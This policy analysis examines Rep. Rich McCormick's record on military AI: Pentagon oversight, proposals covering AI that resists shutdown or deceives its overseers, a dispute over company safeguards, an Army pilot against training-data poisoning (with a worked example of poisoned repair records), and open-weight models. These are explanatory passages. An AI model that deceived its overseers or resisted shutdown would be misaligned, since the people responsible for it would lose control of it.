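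McCormick's concern about the kill chain could support arguments for or against letting drones choose their own targets. China could easily defeat a drone that goes home whenever it is jammed, which is an argument for letting it choose. But an enemy who can jam a drone may also be able to deceive it, and a deceived drone that is allowed to choose targets could attack American troops. McCormick's words don't settle the question because they don't show which failure he fears more.

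### Oversight measures in 2026

The House bill would also create a program to find, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, from development through use. If targeting software mistook ambulances for missile launchers in one command, other commands could learn of the error before they repeated it. The bill would also set up a framework for deploying new AI models faster, so it evidently treats speed and incident reporting as compatible.

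The committee approved the whole bill 44 to 12. MeriTalk reported that every Republican voted for it, so McCormick almost certainly did too, but that vote is weak evidence of his view on incident reporting.

Rep. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, wanted to go much further. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Foushee (2026) proposed that the Pentagon review the catastrophic risks of its advanced AI and report to Congress within 180 days. The review would cover weapons that choose targets without meaningful human control and AI systems that resist being shut down. The amendment would have left Directive 3000.09 in place.

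Her amendment also contained several spending bans. One covered AI that would enable even the semi-autonomous use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Another covered any advanced system that could, after foreseeable modification, seriously deceive the people in charge of it. She defined "advanced" to include every model trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, a level that leading companies passed years ago. It is very hard to prove that a general-purpose model could never deceive anyone, so a strict reading might have removed most of the models on GenAI.mil. Supporters could answer that the Pentagon shouldn't depend on systems whose honesty it cannot establish.

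McCormick's dislike of heavy regulation suggests that he would oppose the bans, but his comments were about civilian rules, and his 2023 remark about "the right guardrails" is too vague to confirm or contradict this. He would find the review alone easier to accept, since it would not delay any weapon and would cover cybersecurity, which he raised with Martell.

Any new rule also needs people to carry it out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the CDAO division responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI. The division had filled three of its ten posts as of February, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The plan's working council did not meet between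 late 2024 and August 2025. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

This shortage also affects reviews under Directive 3000.09, because senior reviewers must confirm that a weapon's AI is consistent with the same plan. Filling the empty posts would probably make some approvals faster and better, so a member who wants faster adoption has good reason to want the division fully staffed, whether or not he shares Foushee's fears. Bacon, the chair of McCormick's subcommittee, had raised a related concern about accountability at a hearing in May 2025.

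### Limits set by AI companies

Some AI companies set their own limits on military use, which puts McCormick's trust in private industry in tension with his wish for military speed. In early 2026 the Pentagon decided that suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. In May the department made agreements with eight other technology companies. The dispute was still going on in October, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

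The Pentagon's case is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military fights, and that a commander can't base plans on a tool its maker may withhold. The company's case is that it knows where its models are unreliable, and that "lawful" is a low standard when the law has few specific rules on AI. McCormick's arguments at Hudson could support either side. He opposes government favoritism among companies, which might make him uneasy about punishing one for its terms, but he also wants American forces to get the best technology quickly.

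The Senate's defense bill would require human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons and make the Pentagon report incidents involving them to Congress. The bill doesn't explain what that judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat behind some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm."

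Gillibrand also joined Senator Jim Banks, the friend McCormick had criticized over chip exports, on a separate bill covering companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model. Vincent quotes Banks defending the bill as protection against adversaries who steal technology and "exploit any weak link." Of the 2026 proposals, this one's rationale is closest to McCormick's concern about Chinese interference.

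## Acquisition, workforce and his amendments to the defense bills

The AI measures McCormick wrote for the fiscal 2027 defense bill reflect the worry about interference that he described to Martell. One amendment would require the Army to try out software that protects its AI systems from theft and tampering. Another calls for a Pentagon briefing on AI models that the department can run on its own computers. Both were in a package of cyber amendments that the House Armed Services Committee took up in June 2026. Neither deals with how a weapon selects targets or how long a person has to check them.

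### The Army security pilot

McCormick's amendment, number 5786 in the committee's log, would give the Army 90 days from the bill's enactment to start a three-year trial of "automated data security posture management" technology. These tools continuously track where an organization's data is, how sensitive it is, and who can open or change it. They alert staff to anything that doesn't meet the organization's security rules, and some can fix the problem automatically.

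Suppose the Army has trained a model on years of repair records to predict which helicopter parts will fail. The tool scans the Army's storage and finds a forgotten copy of those records that thousands of accounts can open, so an administrator locks it. Months later, an account that has never edited the records changes ten thousand entries overnight, making failing gearboxes appear sound. The tool raises an alarm, and staff restore the records from a clean copy before anyone retrains the model.

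The overnight change is an example of data poisoning, in which an attacker alters a model's training data so that the model makes mistakes. The amendment would have the Army judge how well the tools detect and repair such damage at each stage, from development to storage and use. Poisoning is dangerous in military AI because a poisoned model can work normally for months and fail only in the cases the attacker chose.

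But the tools mainly watch data that the Army already holds. They would do little against an enemy who builds a convincing decoy launcher, because the false image would arrive through a working camera and an approved channel. They would also probably miss poisoned text planted on public websites before a company collected it to train a model. Even with perfectly secure data, a model can still mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher if its training data contained too few ambulances. The tools also need permission to read a great deal of Army data, which makes them attractive targets.

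The trial could be very small, because the Army would only have to try one commercial product on one AI system already in use. That system could be a targeting program or one that sorts personnel files. Testing one product could show whether it works, but not whether a competitor's is better. The amendment authorizes no money for the trial, so the Army would have to fund it from elsewhere.

Congress had already asked for a policy on the same danger. Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 law gave the Pentagon 180 days to write security rules for all its AI, covering risks such as data poisoning and unauthorized access, according to the legislative news site Legis1. That deadline fell in mid-June 2026, about two weeks after McCormick's amendment was drafted. His pilot can be read as a test of one way to carry out the policy.

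The trial's schedule is slow, given McCormick's complaints about delay. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the trial could run until March 2030, with the final report due that autumn. By then the products the Army bought in 2027 would probably be out of date. Lawmakers would get some results sooner, because the Army would have to send Congress a progress report within 120 days of starting and another each year.

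A floor amendment by Rep. Ralph Norman of South Carolina would shorten the trial by ending every pilot program in the bill within two years of enactment. The House adopted it by voice vote, according to *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments. McCormick's pilot would last about 21 months if the Army took the full 90 days to start it. That may be an improvement, since 21 months is long enough to find out whether a commercial security product works.

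### The briefing on open-weight models

McCormick's other AI amendment, number 6118, is report language on open-weight models. Developers of these models let users download the weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. Users can then alter the model and run it on their own machines. The amendment notes that this could suit secure settings. The Pentagon would have to brief the committee by March 15, 2027, on how it uses these models, whether it plans to use more of them, and how relevant it thinks they are to military work.

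A unit with no internet connection could keep using an open-weight model, and the developer could not withdraw it in a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. McCormick's text doesn't mention that advantage. The main drawback is that the Pentagon would have to do more of the testing and maintenance itself. Users can also remove a model's safeguards.

The amendment doesn't cover those risks or where the models come from. Leaving out their origin is surprising given McCormick's concern about China and its strength in low-cost models. Bacon's amendment in the same package comes closer to covering origin, as it would have the Pentagon write guidance on identifying certain AI companies and removing their products from its systems.

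The briefing is more likely to happen than the Army pilot, because report language doesn't need the Senate's agreement or the president's signature. The committee has already filed its report as H. Rept. 119-698, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026). The Pentagon would brief a committee led by Smith, who may well ask about the risks McCormick left out.

### What he publicizes

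McCormick mentioned neither amendment when he announced his work on the bill. His office's release, *Congressman McCormick's Contributions To The Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), lists counter-drone systems, small turbine engines and microelectronic power amplifiers made in North Georgia, along with firefighting aircraft, prescription drugs and programs to improve troops' health and performance. Counter-drone systems may use AI to spot or track drones, but the release doesn't describe them that way.

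McCormick presented the list as amendments that directly benefit Georgia, and neither AI measure names a place or product there, so their omission doesn't show that he thinks they are unimportant. He could have made a local case for the Army pilot, since the Army's cyber command is at Fort Gordon in Georgia. He may have thought that voters care more about jobs and medicine than about data security.

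The two amendments also don't show that McCormick had to overcome opposition. According to his release, the committee reviewed nearly 1,000 amendments, while MeriTalk counted about 70 that it considered individually. Most of the rest went into packages, and all seven subcommittee packages passed by voice vote, according to Legis1. Members therefore didn't have to go on record for or against the Army pilot.

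His claim about the previous year's bill is harder to assess. In September 2025, the Office of Congressman Rich McCormick's *Congressman Rich McCormick Voted On The Passage Of FY26 National Defense Authorization* (2025) credited him with more than 40 provisions. It named only one, the ROTOR Act, which calls for a study of cancer rates among military helicopter crews, and does not show how many of the others concern AI.

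Large totals are also common. Austin Scott, another Georgia Republican, had 50 amendments adopted at the 2026 markup and 15 more provisions in the draft, according to his office's *Rep. Austin Scott on HASC Passage of FY27 NDAA*. Such counts can include requests for briefings as well as changes in the law.

The fiscal 2026 law has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The House cyber subcommittee's draft had sections on AI security, generative AI and adding AI to annual cybersecurity training, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The section headings don't name sponsors. McCormick could have suggested any of these ideas to the subcommittee's staff, but he didn't claim credit for any of them in his release.

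### The votes and the bill's progress

McCormick's June release gives the committee's vote on the fiscal 2027 bill as 42 to 12, but Scott's office gives it as 44 to 12. The second count is almost certainly right, because it adds up to 56 members, as do other recorded votes in the markup, such as the 29 to 27 vote on the names of Army bases that Roll Call reported.

The full House passed the bill on July 22 by 216 to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). MeriTalk reported 219 to 206, but the Washington Examiner's *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war* reported that 205 Democrats and seven Republicans voted against it, which matches the total of 212. McCormick was not one of the seven, so he very probably voted for it. He was not the named sponsor of any of the roughly 320 floor amendments on the Cloakroom's list.

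The Senate's version stalled in July, and the House Armed Services Committee page for the bill lists no final text. Negotiators could drop the Army pilot even if the House version contains it. If Congress doesn't finish the bill before the new Congress begins in January, the bill dies and McCormick will have to offer his pilot again from the minority. He would probably have a fair chance, because Democrats would have little reason to object to a small security trial.

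### Contracts and government ownership

McCormick's views on how the Pentagon should buy AI are known mainly from his general remarks about business. At the Hudson Institute in 2025 he said, "we need to redo the way we do military contracts." He had just argued against energy subsidies, saying that governments lose money when they try to guess which companies will succeed. He admitted that the military had gained something from supporting particular technologies, but he wanted it to be even-handed so that "the real winners come out ahead."

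McCormick opposed the government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel because he thought officials would protect a company they partly owned and so squeeze out smaller, more inventive competitors. He accepted past bailouts in which companies repaid the government and it gave up its shares. He also favored joint projects between government and business, as long as the government didn't become an investor.

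His argument is strong for AI software, where many companies can compete and a small one may have the best product. It is much weaker for advanced chips, because very few companies can make them and McCormick himself wants more production in the United States in case something happens to Taiwan. Supporters of the Intel stake can argue that the country can't let its main domestic chipmaker fail, and that taxpayers who pay for the rescue should share in any profit. McCormick would rather help every company through low taxes and deductions for research, but a tax deduction may not be enough to keep a struggling chip factory open.

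The Pentagon also has to choose winners because it is the customer. The most it can do is choose fairly, by giving every bidder the same test and buying the product that does best. McCormick praised Trump's first-term effort to remove 2,800 pages of rules, including rules on bidding for government contracts. Some of those pages were surely useless, but others may have stopped officials from giving work to a favorite. A reform that follows his principle would have to keep the rules that make competition fair and cut those that only slow it down.

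McCormick didn't say at Hudson which rules he would cut. Two other Republicans made more specific requests in the 2026 cyber package, and both fit his views well. Rep. Trent Kelly of Mississippi asked for a briefing on building classified software faster, including with companies that don't normally work for the Pentagon. Crank asked what small companies pay to get the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, because he feared the cost keeps newcomers out.

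McCormick used shipbuilding to illustrate the effects of delay. He said the country's best naval program was about six months late and 150 percent over budget, and that a Korean builder such as Hyundai would consider that "obscene." He blamed regulation, though American yards also have too few skilled workers, and the Navy often changes a design after construction begins.

Delay can be worse for software than for ships, because an AI model that arrives two years late may be obsolete. Software is also easier to fix after delivery, so the Pentagon can start with a small release and improve it. The CDAO's 45-day contract awards are a step in the direction McCormick wants, but they save time only in signing the contract, and the office must still find out whether the product works.

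### Products made in Georgia

McCormick's June release is in tension with his remarks at Hudson, where he complained about people who are "more worried about where that part is produced than producing it efficiently." Seven months later, he promoted counter-drone systems, engines and amplifiers to his constituents on the grounds that Georgians make them.

Such requests have a reasonable defense. The Constitution gives Congress control of spending, and members often know about factories in their districts that Pentagon officials have overlooked. The military needs counter-drone systems wherever they come from. Funding a type of product also doesn't guarantee a particular company the contract, so a competitor from Ohio could still win it. In his 2025 release, McCormick said he wanted "an even playing field" for Georgia's defense businesses, which would fit his principle if larger contractors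 had been shutting them out.

But every member can say the same, and the money has to come from somewhere. Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026) describes a $500 million increase for a destroyer, proposed by Rep. Jared Golden of Maine, which builds such ships. Golden's amendment took the money from submarine support ships, upgrades to smaller warships and work on a refueling aircraft. The committee approved it in a package without debate, so nobody had to defend the trade in public, though it may have been a good one.

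McCormick's own requests may favor a particular supplier, depending on how he wrote them. He was consistent if he asked for more counter-drone systems and left the Army to compare suppliers, but if his wording suited only the Georgia product, he did what he criticized at Hudson. His release doesn't give the amounts or the conditions, and it argues for the products mainly by saying where they come from.

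### Foreign students and skilled immigration

At the July 2023 hearing, McCormick worried about Chinese students at Georgia Tech taking American technology home. Kitchen replied that most foreign research students stay in the United States. His answer suggests that a strict limit on such students would keep out many researchers who would otherwise stay.

At Hudson two years later, McCormick said that India and China together had half a million students in the United States and that most would go home to compete with it. He seems not to have accepted Kitchen's point, but the two men may have been talking about different groups, since Kitchen meant research students and McCormick counted all students. Most doctoral students in AI could stay even if most undergraduates leave.

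McCormick also spoke favorably of immigration at Hudson, despite his worry about students. He said America led the world because it had imported talent, citing Elon Musk as an example. He credited immigrants with much of the wealth of his district, where he said about 120,000 Indians live. He hoped that a more nationalistic country would not become isolationist, and he regretted that some Republicans were moving that way.

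Hsu, the host, asked McCormick about the new $100,000 fee on H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. McCormick didn't say whether he supported the fee. He wanted the country to set immigration "per year, per need," in farming, hotels and health care as well as technology, and not to admit people without limit while young Americans can't find entry-level AI jobs. A high fee would hurt small companies most, and he says government should not squeeze them out.

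He also didn't say who would decide what the country needs. If officials set a number for each occupation every year, they would have to predict which industries will grow, and he thinks governments do that badly. Letting employers decide would fit his economic views better, but unemployed graduates might object.

His two positions are mostly compatible, because the country could admit skilled people freely and keep some of them away from sensitive work until it has checked them. The House took roughly this approach in July 2026, when it voted to bar citizens of certain countries from the non-public parts of the national laboratories but exempted permanent residents. It was a voice vote, so there is no record of how McCormick voted. If he is right that most students leave, he also has a good reason to make it easier for the best of them to stay, because the United States helps pay for their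 training and then loses the benefit.

Commercial AI is the harder case. A Chinese graduate might work at a private company on a general-purpose model that the Pentagon later adapts for military planning. Her work would not be secret at the time, so rules for secret laboratories would not cover her. Keeping her out would protect the model but might deprive the company of one of its best engineers. McCormick asked at Hudson what to do about foreigners working in the most secret areas of cybersecurity, but didn't discuss this more ordinary situation.

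### Training service members

Immigration can't quickly solve the military's own shortage of AI skills, because jobs that require a security clearance generally go to citizens. The armed forces have to train people they already have. McCormick's Army pilot would require the Army to teach the relevant staff to install and maintain the security tool and interpret its data. That would help a small group of specialists.

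McCormick's pilot would not help an officer decide whether to trust a list of targets. An amendment by Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, would help more because it would require training that reduces overconfidence in AI as part of the Pentagon's testing and instruction. The amendment went into the same package as the pilot, and McCormick could easily support it, since it would not stop the military from using any system.

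Speaking about American education at Hudson, McCormick said the country had done "a horrible job of developing kids into technologies." In 2026, Rep. Jen Kiggans, a Virginia Republican with a similar complaint, offered an amendment asking the Pentagon to report on how it could find and teach the most gifted science and mathematics students, including those in military families. Teaching those students could be valuable in ten or fifteen years. But only about one in forty GenAI.mil users had received training by May 2026, and neither Kiggans's proposed report nor McCormick's pilot would do much for the rest.
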